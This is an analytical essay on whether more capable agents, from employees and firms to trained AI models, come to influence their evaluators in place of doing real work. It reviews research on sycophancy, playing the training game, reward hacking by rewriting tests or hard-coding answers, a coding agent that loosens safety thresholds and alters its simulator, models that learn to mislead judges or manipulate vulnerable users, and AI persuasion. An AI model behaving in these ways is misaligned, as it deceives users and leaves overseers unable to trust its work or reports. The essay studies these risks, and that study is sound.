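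In the second study, 108 students went through two interviews at least ten days apart. One was an informal conversation in a departmental kitchen, where they were told to answer honestly. In the other, a faculty member in formal clothes interviewed them as if for a place on an attractive master's programme, and the top 5 per cent won 50 euros. More able students improved slightly more from the honest interview to the simulated selection interview (a correlation of 0.19), and students who reported more faking also improved more (0.31). But a given amount of faking did not help more able students more than others, and the estimated difference was close to zero.

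Small samples like these can easily miss a modest effect. The students in the second study had all passed a strict admissions process, so they varied less in ability than working adults do. The interviewers also asked every student the same 20 questions and scored the answers against fixed examples, which makes interviewers harder to charm. Buehl and Melchers think a looser interview might have given a different result. If so, the value of cleverness would depend on how the evaluator works as well as on the interviewee's skill.

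In their first study, a favourable attitude towards faking correlated at 0.58 with admitting to it, three times as strong as the link with ability. People who scored high on sincerity, fairness and modesty reported much less faking. These are all self-reports, and someone who will admit to lying in an interview may also be more willing to say that lying is acceptable. Still, differences in faking seem to come more from willingness than from ability.

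Buehl and Melchers found that social skill made no difference in their interviews, although they measured it with an unreliable self-report scale. They cite earlier studies of employees in which managing impressions earned better ratings for the politically skilled, whose supervisors were also less likely to see their flattery as manipulation. These studies show that some people are better than others at influencing a boss, but the third premise requires this ability to grow along with ability at the job, which is a different skill.

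### Skill, size and position

Successful firms often have more influence than others, but this may not mean that influence grows with skill. In *Connecting to Power* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti combined records of Italian firms, workers and local politicians from 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as politically connected if it employed a local politician. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to have such connections and much less likely to innovate, which the economists call the leadership paradox. Connected firms survived longer and grew more in employment and revenue, but not in productivity.

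The argument about capable agents predicts this pattern, in which the strongest firms put relatively more into influence and less into better products. But market leaders are not necessarily more skilful. They are larger and have more to protect, and some may owe their position to their connections.

Size alone can raise the return to influence. A friendly councillor who speeds up permits might save a firm 1 per cent of its revenue each year. That is €10,000 for a firm with revenue of €1 million and €1 million for a firm a hundred times as large, but the councillor's salary is about the same at both. But size does not explain the lack of innovation, because a process that cuts costs by 1 per cent is also worth a hundred times as much to the larger firm.

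Market power can explain why the return to influence, relative to invention, is higher for a market leader than for a challenger, even if the leader is no better at its work or at lobbying. The leader gains less from the same invention because its new product takes some sales from its old one, while a challenger's new product takes sales from the leader. A political connection that keeps challengers out also protects all the profits the leader already has.

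The same confusion can arise with people. A senior manager may spend more time on office politics than a junior one because the senior manager sits in the meetings where budgets are decided, even if he or she is no cleverer. Comparing leaders with challengers, or managers with juniors, therefore cannot separate the effect of skill from that of position. That would require comparing firms of similar size and market share that differ in how good they are at what they make, or people at the same rank who differ in how well they do the job.

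## How far the argument carries over to trained AI systems

Unlike a salesperson who decides to lobby for a discount, an AI model can come to influence its evaluators without deciding to, because training makes any behavior that scored well more common. So the argument about capable agents carries over only if training can take the place of the worker's choice in the economists' models.

### Selection instead of choice

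As an invented example, suppose a model flatters the user in 1 per cent of its answers, and raters score those answers slightly higher than the rest. If each round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.01, then after 1,000 rounds the model flatters in more than 99 per cent of its answers. Nobody intended this, and the raters may not know that they favour flattery. Training could not have reinforced flattery if the model had never produced any.

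Training stops making a system more flattering when flattery no longer scores better than plain speech, perhaps because raters tire of it. Similarly, the analyst dividing ten hours between work and influence stops adjusting when an extra hour of either would earn the same. Selection can therefore reach the same balance that a worker would choose by calculation, which is why economists' models may apply to a system that makes no such calculation.

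Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect selection to favour influence in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because success is hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, since it makes trial and error far more powerful. In the two-activity model, help whose value becomes clear only years later has almost no visibility when an evaluator scores it.

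*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) applies the argument to a hypothetical future model that understands its own training. The model would know its raters' views the way a literature student knows a professor's politics. Wherever the raters were wrong and the model knew better, repeating their mistake would score higher than correcting it. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s that discovers the Earth goes round the Sun. A model that understands its training could also score higher by making a company's supply chain more efficient day to day while leaving it more exposed to rare shortages, which people tend to underrate. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

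Cotra thinks better raters would change how a model games its training but wouldn't stop it. A model that is always honest can at best tie with one that lies only when lying scores higher, and it ties only if training contains no case in which the model could tell that lying would score higher. Some researchers hope that training will favour honesty anyway because it is a simpler strategy. Cotra thinks it is dangerous to bet that a training method will be powerful enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to find a strategy that reliably scores higher. This is a scenario rather than evidence, and it assumes that developers take only the most obvious precautions. But it connects influence with skill, since the model has to know more than its raters and know what they like.

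Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the claim that a model will aim at whatever scores well. If developers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, they reinforce whatever computations led it to the bin, and those are probably about rubbish. If the robot later learns that a button produces the reward, it has no particular reason to press the button. Turner adds that evolution selected for leaving descendants but did not produce creatures that aim at exactly that.

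Christiano replied in the comments that once a model understands the world well, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will outscore simply trying to do the task. The discussion then focused on how often pursuing reward and doing the task lead to different actions. A model that already cares about the task could avoid a reward button. But Lukas Finnveden pointed out that if people rate every answer, working out what the rater will like raises the reward a little almost every time. Human-feedback training looks much more like the second situation. Turner later limited the essay's scope to one family of training methods. In any case, the objection is about what models aim for, and the flattery in the example above spread without any such aim.

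Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motives would score equally well in training. A model might care about scoring well for its own sake. It might have another long-term goal, such as power, and score well to stay in use. Or it might have no general aim, only a set of habits that score well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or, in an example from *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, saying sycophantic things. These models would all behave alike in training but could behave very differently afterwards. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a motive to score well is plausible because it is simple and applies to every task, but calls it far from certain.

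A model already in use can also decide, while reasoning, to influence its evaluation. An agent with a failing test may consider both fixing the code and rewriting the test, and choose to rewrite the test. This is much closer to an employee's decision. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current systems routinely hard-code test answers and downplay problems in order to score well, though still somewhat incoherently.

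### An employee and a trained model

Although a model earns no wage, *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that economists can still treat an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the task. Its evidence is that some models decide how long to think and that the effort setting defaults to a middle level. The same evidence is at least as consistent with the company that runs the model, and pays for its computing, doing the maximising. A company with that motive might reduce effort where users cannot see it, but that would be ordinary shirking rather than an attempt to influence evaluators.

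Extra effort is also easy for a model to supply. The analyst had only ten hours, so each hour of flattery came out of the report. If the analyst could instead buy any number of hours at a fixed price, influence would no longer crowd out work. The ratio of influence to work would still be (b/(v·a))², but halving the price would quadruple the hours spent on each. Influence and work can still conflict over content. However long a model thinks, its answer cannot both warn users that their business plan will fail and tell them what they hope to hear. Sycophancy therefore still does harm when extra effort is easy to supply, whereas polishing the cover page does little harm to the report.

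A salesperson learns from perhaps a few hundred deals a year, while training can score a model's outputs millions of times and so find quirks in an evaluator that no employee would notice. The scores make the model better both at its tasks and at pleasing the evaluator, so the third premise, that influence skill keeps up with productive skill, is more plausible for AI models than for people.

A trick that one copy of a model learns in training is available to every copy. Evaluators benefit too, because tests on one copy are informative about the rest, and a developer can ask a model the same question a thousand times with one detail changed. De Janvry and colleagues had to recruit thousands of graduates to make a similar comparison. Copies can also judge each other's work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that an AI system that delegates tasks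 to others faces the same difficulties as an employer, since each helper has private information and may have its own goals.

Reputation restrains people who expect to meet the same evaluator again. A model's reputation belongs mostly to its developer, and a model that cares only about its current score loses nothing if someone later discovers that it manipulated the evaluator. Redwood Research suggests a test for finding such models. Developers would truthfully offer a model a high reward for misbehaving in a sealed-off setting and see whether it accepts. A model that cares about staying in use would decline, so concern for the future makes a model more careful but not more honest.

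The largest difference is probably that developers can alter a model's objectives directly, while employers mostly have to accept the values people already have. According to a comment on Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, Anthropic trains its models on documents about those models, and OpenAI teaches its models a written specification of how to behave. If these methods work, they undermine the fourth premise, that the agent cares about the assessment and not about the work. They can also backfire, because a model trained against a warning sign may stop showing the sign but still have the motive.

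### More qualities than the evaluation covers

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described a model's reward as an incomplete contract in 2019, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits them with explaining reward hacking in that way. Wang and Huang turn the idea into a full model. The agent's output has N qualities, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The developer values quality i at w_i, and the evaluation rewards it at r_i if it covers it. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, B, with diminishing returns on each quality, and behaves as if quality i had the weight

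λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)·w_i if it does not

As before, λ is the weight given to the evaluation, which Wang and Huang call the alignment gap. The distortion index, D_i, is the agent's weight on quality i divided by the developer's. For every quality the evaluation misses, D_i is 1 − λ, its lowest possible value.

Suppose a developer cares equally about an answer's accuracy, its pleasantness, and its usefulness a year later, which raters cannot see. Suppose also that λ is 0.5, the agent has 12 units of effort, and returns grow with the square root of effort.

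| Quality | Developer's weight | Evaluation's weight | Distortion index | Best effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Pleasantness | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Usefulness a year later | 1 | none | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

The answer is worth 11 per cent less to the developer than the best one the agent could have written.

By Proposition 1, some loss of this kind is unavoidable whenever the evaluation misses a quality and λ is above zero. The proof is by contradiction. If an unevaluated quality received more effort than in the ideal division, every evaluated quality would too, because the unevaluated quality's relative weight has fallen furthest. The total would then exceed the budget. Since the ideal division is the only best one, any other is worth less.

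Wang and Huang also claim that developers can use D to predict which qualities will get too much effort, namely those with a D above 1. But in the table, accuracy has a D of 1.1 and gets a third less effort than it should, because pleasantness draws so much away. Ranking qualities by D is still informative when they all have the same curve of returns and matter equally, but a D of 1 does not separate the qualities that get too much effort from those that get too little.

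The proposition does not imply any trend. Doubling the budget of the agent in the table would double its effort on each quality and leave the loss at 11 per cent. The loss does depend on λ, and at λ = 0.1 it would be only 0.7 per cent, so an "unavoidable" loss can be small.

Wang and Huang propose measuring λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. This would work for an agent that games the score on purpose and stops when nobody is scoring. But a model that has learned to flatter out of habit would do so in both conditions, so the comparison would put its λ near zero.

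### Counting tools

Proposition 2 is about agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent used it properly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passed the right results from one to the other. If every pair matters, an agent with 5 tools has 15 qualities to check, one with 20 has 210, and one with 100 has 5,050. A developer who runs three checks per tool covers everything at 5 tools, 29 per cent at 20 and 6 per cent at 100. Coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable.

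An evaluator might avoid this problem by judging the finished job as a whole. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the agent feedback in only one dimension. They seem to confuse the number of scores an evaluator reports with the number of qualities that affect those scores. The reward in their own model is a single weighted sum that influences effort on all K qualities. Similarly, a shop owner who judges a new website by its sales is checking dozens of interactions with one figure, though a noisy one.

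They also conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as tools multiply, on the ground that Proposition 1 shows distortion rising as coverage falls. The proposition does not show this, and in the model the loss can shrink as coverage falls. With many equally important qualities, a λ of 0.5, square-root returns, and an evaluation that rewards whatever it covers at its true value, the loss peaks at 5.7 per cent when the evaluation misses two thirds of the qualities. The loss is 3.5 per cent when it misses 90 per cent, and approaches zero as coverage disappears, because an agent that nobody evaluates is guided only by its own concern for the work, which weights the qualities correctly. The loss also depends on how the evaluation's weights change as coverage falls. If the evaluation keeps its total weight and concentrates it on the qualities it still covers, the loss is about 45 per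 cent when it misses 90 per cent of the qualities.

The argument does not depend on a model's skill, since a model that became twice as good with the same tools would face the same coverage. Skill matters only indirectly, because developers tend to give more capable models more tools. The proposition can be tested cleanly by giving one model more and more tools and seeing whether the qualities its evaluators don't check get worse.

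### A threshold and a trap

Wang and Huang conjecture that a capable enough agent will stop taking its evaluation as given and spend some effort making its work harder to assess. They assume that the evaluation's effective coverage never rises as B grows, where B is their measure of capability, although it stands for the amount of effort available and not for skill. They assume this because more capable agents produce longer and more complex work, and a score of fixed length captures a smaller share of it. But an evaluator only needs to know how good the work is. A more capable agent might also write shorter code, or attach a proof that a computer can check. Coverage may well fall, but this argument about information does not show that it must.

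The first conjecture is that an agent puts its whole budget, B, into work until B reaches a threshold, because the first hours of work are so valuable. Above the threshold, further work adds so little that the agent gains more by degrading the evaluation. Wang and Huang have not finished the proof. They have not shown that the advantage of degrading keeps rising with B, so an agent might cross the threshold and later cross back.

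A larger gap is that the model gives the agent no reason to degrade the evaluation. When the evaluation stops covering a quality, the agent loses the reward for it and gains nothing. Wang and Huang assume, but do not derive, a benefit that grows with B. Such a benefit could arise if evaluators gave credit for what they can no longer check, like Hakenes and Schnabel's regulator, who approves arguments that are too hard to follow.

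Suppose such a benefit exists, e hours of work on a task add 4√e points to the score, and each hour of manipulation adds half a point. After 16 hours of work, another hour of work also adds about half a point. An agent with fewer than 16 hours spends them all working, while one with 40 hours works for 16 and manipulates for 24. This threshold exists because the first minute of manipulation has only a modest return, unlike the first minute of influence in the analyst's example.

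The threshold also exists because there is only one task. With three such tasks, the 40-hour agent would have no time for manipulation, since it would have to work 48 hours before another hour on any of them earned only half a point. People tend to give more capable systems more and harder work, which keeps the agent below the threshold as long as the work grows as fast as its capability. If the new tasks are also harder to judge, the agent can cross the threshold again. At half the visibility, it works only 4 hours on each task and spends the other 28 of its 40 hours on manipulation.

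The second conjecture is a capability trap, a range in which a more capable agent leaves the developer worse off. In the example with one task, real quality stops rising but doesn't fall, because the agent keeps working for 16 hours however large its budget. For quality to fall, manipulation has to replace work that the agent was already doing. Suppose a set of tests is worth 20 points, e hours of honest work again earn 4√e points, and rewriting the tests takes 20 hours and guarantees full marks. An agent that cares only about its score and has 19 hours works honestly and earns 17.4. With 20 hours, it rewrites the tests and produces nothing of value. At 25 hours, honest work also earns full marks, so an agent with even a slight concern for quality works honestly again. The trap lies between 20 and 25 hours and disappears if rewriting the tests takes longer than passing them honestly.

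Wang and Huang present this as a formal version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. In their version, only the agent's budget changes, not its objective. Whether today's models are near such a point is an empirical question. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of long coding tasks, finds less reward hacking in stronger models, though it finds some in every model tested.

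### When a fixed measure turns harmful

In other formal work, harder optimisation can do harm even though the agent is not assumed to tamper with anything. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which an agent maximises a measure that leaves out some of what people value. When its budget is limited, the agent drives everything the measure omits to its lowest possible level. This agent is Wang and Huang's with a λ of 1.

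The outcome may still be an improvement. In Neth's example, people value the sum of happiness and beauty, the measure counts only happiness, and resources allow at most about 4.25 of either one without the other. Maximising the measure lowers total value from 6 to about 4.25 if people start with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if they start with 2 of each. Neth concludes that harm is guaranteed only if the present state is already balanced enough that losing some omitted feature entirely would be worse, and finds this condition plausible for much of what people care about. Neth proposes stopping optimisation when things start to get worse, but an evaluator less capable than the agent would have difficulty telling when that happens.

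*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) traces the harm to how the measure's errors are distributed. Suppose a developer keeps only the highest-scoring of many candidate models. Choosing from more candidates keeps helping if extreme quality is more common than extreme error. If extreme errors are more common, the top scorers are increasingly models that the measure overrates, and real quality can fall.

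Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closest to proving a capability trap. Their agent knows its environment fully and maximises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. In their example, a utility company's coding agent has to reduce power cuts and pass simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator. An incompetent agent could not have done either. They prove that an agent like theirs can be safe only if its objective contains a minimum amount of information about what people want. They also prove that, with much less information, there is always an objective that does better than an uninformed policy when optimised to some limited degree. In practice, developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or keeping a model close to its earlier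 behaviour. This is the nearest equivalent of the weak incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure.

How worrying the first result is depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how likely a given outcome is to be attainable, and nobody has measured either. In the simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, a given outcome is attainable one time in a million, and the agent must end up safe at least half the time, the objective needs about 2.3 million bits of information. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues think safe outcomes are so much rarer that the real figure is millions or billions of terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes,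 and argue that the objective still needs a very large amount of information because similar outcomes tend to be unattainable together. The theorems apply to a fixed objective, whereas developers revise theirs when they notice a failure. Marklund and colleagues accept that developers can patch any single failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

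## Whether AI systems learn to win human approval rather than earn it

People may approve an AI model's answer because it is good or only because it looks good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to separate the two by measuring how often answers were right as well as how often people approved them. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for human-feedback training.)

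### Better arguments for the same answers

The researchers trained two language models that are small by today's standards. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both models' work could be checked, because readers without a time limit had already determined the right answers to the questions and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

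For the questions, a reward model replaced human raters during training. One version imitated people's judgments of similar answers, and the other imitated ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website whose visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. There were too few human judgments of programs to imitate, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program. The rule's results matched the judges' verdicts nearly as well as the judges' verdicts matched one another.

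People then judged the models' work on 250 questions from each task, without knowing whether it was produced before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
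|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the change.

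These figures also give a rough measure of visibility. About half of the answers about passages were right, both before and after training. When exactly half are right, the gap between a right answer's chance of approval and a wrong answer's is 1 − 2 × (error rate). With the general ratings, this gap shrank from 18 points to 4. With judgments of similar answers, it fell from 14 points to −17, so a wrong answer had become more likely to win approval than a right one.

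Depending on the case, between 71 and 90 per cent of the judges made more errors on the trained model's output than on the untrained model's, though they put in no less effort. The readers used their full three minutes on both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more convincing and its arguments no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed the student's first test.

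In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, which the model earned only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model had learned to choose better answers but not to explain them, and judges often marked themselves unsure. Wrong answers misled the judges much less often than after ordinary training. This is close to a direct observation of low visibility, since a real improvement barely affected the judges' assessment. A developer who had only the approval figures would have preferred the models whose correctness had not improved.

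### Stories cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment but came to dispute it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut off each passage after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average passage has about 5,000. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. When they reran the original code, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

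They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer base model that could handle the length, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training as the reward rose. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. They reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, and that programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that confused the students.

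In terms of the two-activity model, I would say the original set-up made productive work almost worthless. Without access to the story, the model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the model could score well only by arguing well. Giving both models the story raised the productivity of that work and its visibility to the reward model, and training then improved the answers.

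The correction therefore weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary training, but the result is still what the model predicts for an evaluator that sees nothing.

The correction also has limits. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three cases and did not repeat the human judging. Their trained model still got 28 per cent of answers wrong, and those errors may have become harder to spot.

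*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after human-feedback training. After training, more than 80 per cent of its answers received the top rating, an increase of 48 per cent. On a set of marketplace tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The comparison does not show how much of the higher rating came from this language, because the answers may have improved in other ways.

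### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish paid raters, whose job is to judge answers, from users, who click a thumbs-up when an answer pleases them. They think the problem has already appeared in real products trained on users' clicks.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of them vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

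An invented example shows why a model might manipulate only vulnerable users. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and a manipulative answer scores 10 with them and 2 with anyone else, while an honest answer scores 7 with everyone. Honesty towards everyone averages 7, manipulating everyone averages 2.16, and manipulating only the vulnerable users averages 7.06. In this example, a model that cannot tell users apart does best by being honest, but one that becomes skilled enough to identify the vulnerable users does best by manipulating them and being honest with the rest. This is also hard to catch, because a developer who read 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

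The simulation shows what training can reinforce, but not how often real people reward manipulation. In the best-known case, the feedback came from real users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

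OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off". OpenAI launched it anyway because it had done well in A/B tests, which give the new version to some users and compare their reactions with those of the rest. Users' short-term approval was thus both part of the training reward and the deciding check on the result, so the check missed the same problem as the reward.

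The episode is good evidence that models influence their evaluators outside the laboratory. It is also fair evidence that this behaviour responds to incentives, since it changed when OpenAI changed the reward, though the update included other changes too. It provides almost no evidence about the effect of greater capability, because OpenAI retrained an existing model and did not build a much more capable one. Users noticed within days, which suggests that crude flattery is fairly easy to spot.

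These studies and the GPT-4o episode concern models from 2024 and 2025, so they do not show whether the stronger models of 2026 are more sycophantic. Comparing old and new models would not show whether greater capability is the cause, because developers also change their training methods as they make models more capable. A better test would be to train models of different sizes in the same way, ask each one the same questions from users with opposite opinions, and count how often its answer changes to match the user's opinion.

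### Out-arguing the champions

Researchers have measured persuasion in much more detail than flattery, partly because the experiments are easy to set up. They can instruct a model to argue for something and ask people's opinions before and after. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, typically chatted for 14 minutes with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The shifts below are relative to a chat about something other than politics.

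| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, and typically 10,000 earlier conversations at work | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours of paid research, and practice with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
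| AI models | An instruction to argue with information | About 12.9 |

No individual human persuader did better than the AI models' average. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached champions. A typical conversation with an unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with 12 for the restricted one.

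Speed helps a model with honest explanation as much as with persuasion, as it would an analyst who does everything twice as fast, but its benefit is limited by how much people can read. Six or seven replies of 294 words total about 1,900 words, which take about eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In a 14-minute conversation, a stronger model could not gain much more by writing more and would have to choose its claims better.

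Participants could not tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

### Size, training and accuracy

Beating champions shows how persuasive AI models are, but the argument about capable agents depends on how fast persuasive skill grows as other skills improve. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion, about a sixth of the study's average shift of 9.4 points.

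If skill at influencing raters grew at the same rate as skill at political persuasion, the two-activity model would predict a shift towards influence only if productivity times visibility grew by less than a sixth with each tenfold increase in computing. The comparison is rough, because persuasion is measured in points of opinion rather than units of work, but it shows that the third premise can fail even while models become steadily more persuasive.

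Training methods made more difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers treated as equally large differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain they predict from a hundredfold increase in computing. They also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, size made no reliable difference. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found large differences between developers. In its experiments with 19,145 people, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

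Persuasiveness seems to depend more on what developers train for than on general capability. This is only partly reassuring, because choosing the reply that a reward model scores as most persuasive closely resembles human-feedback training, with persuasion in place of approval.

In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

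However, a model instructed to invent facts made more false claims without being more persuasive, so accuracy probably fell as a side effect of packing in more claims. Listeners respond to the number of claims and do not check them, so their reactions do not reward accuracy. This fits Wang and Huang's account of qualities that an evaluation misses. Among models that the researchers trained identically, larger ones were more accurate, so capability raised real quality as well as persuasiveness.

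Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it. Training on such ratings would have favoured the model that misled people. But instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

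*Just the Facts* (2026) removed one element at a time from conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs. A model that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. A model that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. Much of a model's persuasiveness therefore comes from its ability to find and explain relevant facts, as does much of its usefulness. This overlap makes it more plausible that skill at influence and skill at productive work grow together, as the third premise requires.

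### Opinions about policy and judgments of work

Chatbots seem to persuade people less in ordinary use than in studies. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, it argued covertly against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world.

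This is less reassuring about evaluators, whose job is to read the work and reach a verdict. A rater scoring an answer is in much the same position as a participant in an open conversation, and the subject comes up every time. It also matters less that persuasion fades, because training uses the rating a person gives at the time. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the main experiments, but a good impression only has to last until the rater gives a score.

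In other ways, political persuasion is a poor guide to how models influence judgments of their own work. Most political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so a change of mind is not necessarily a mistake. Participants in the persuasion experiments had nothing to lose by being wrong, whereas the judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues earned more for correct verdicts and could check the passage or run the program. The persuasive models had also been told to persuade. The persuasion experiments therefore measure how well models can persuade, and whether a model uses that ability on its evaluators depends on what its training rewards.

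An AI can also win people's approval without influencing their choices. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity after discussing it with ChatGPT, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. A model trained on ratings that reflected this preference would have learned to be more agreeable without becoming more influential.

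People resist persuasion more when they know what the persuader wants. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants who saw the chatbot's persuasive instructions before talking to it changed their views less on all 60 issues, while a plain label made little difference. A general warning that people can set chatbots up to persuade also helped in the two studies of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Powell's managers likewise discount a slant they expect. Raters can do this only if they know which way the model's answers lean, and when training has produced the slant by accident, both raters and developers may not know its direction.

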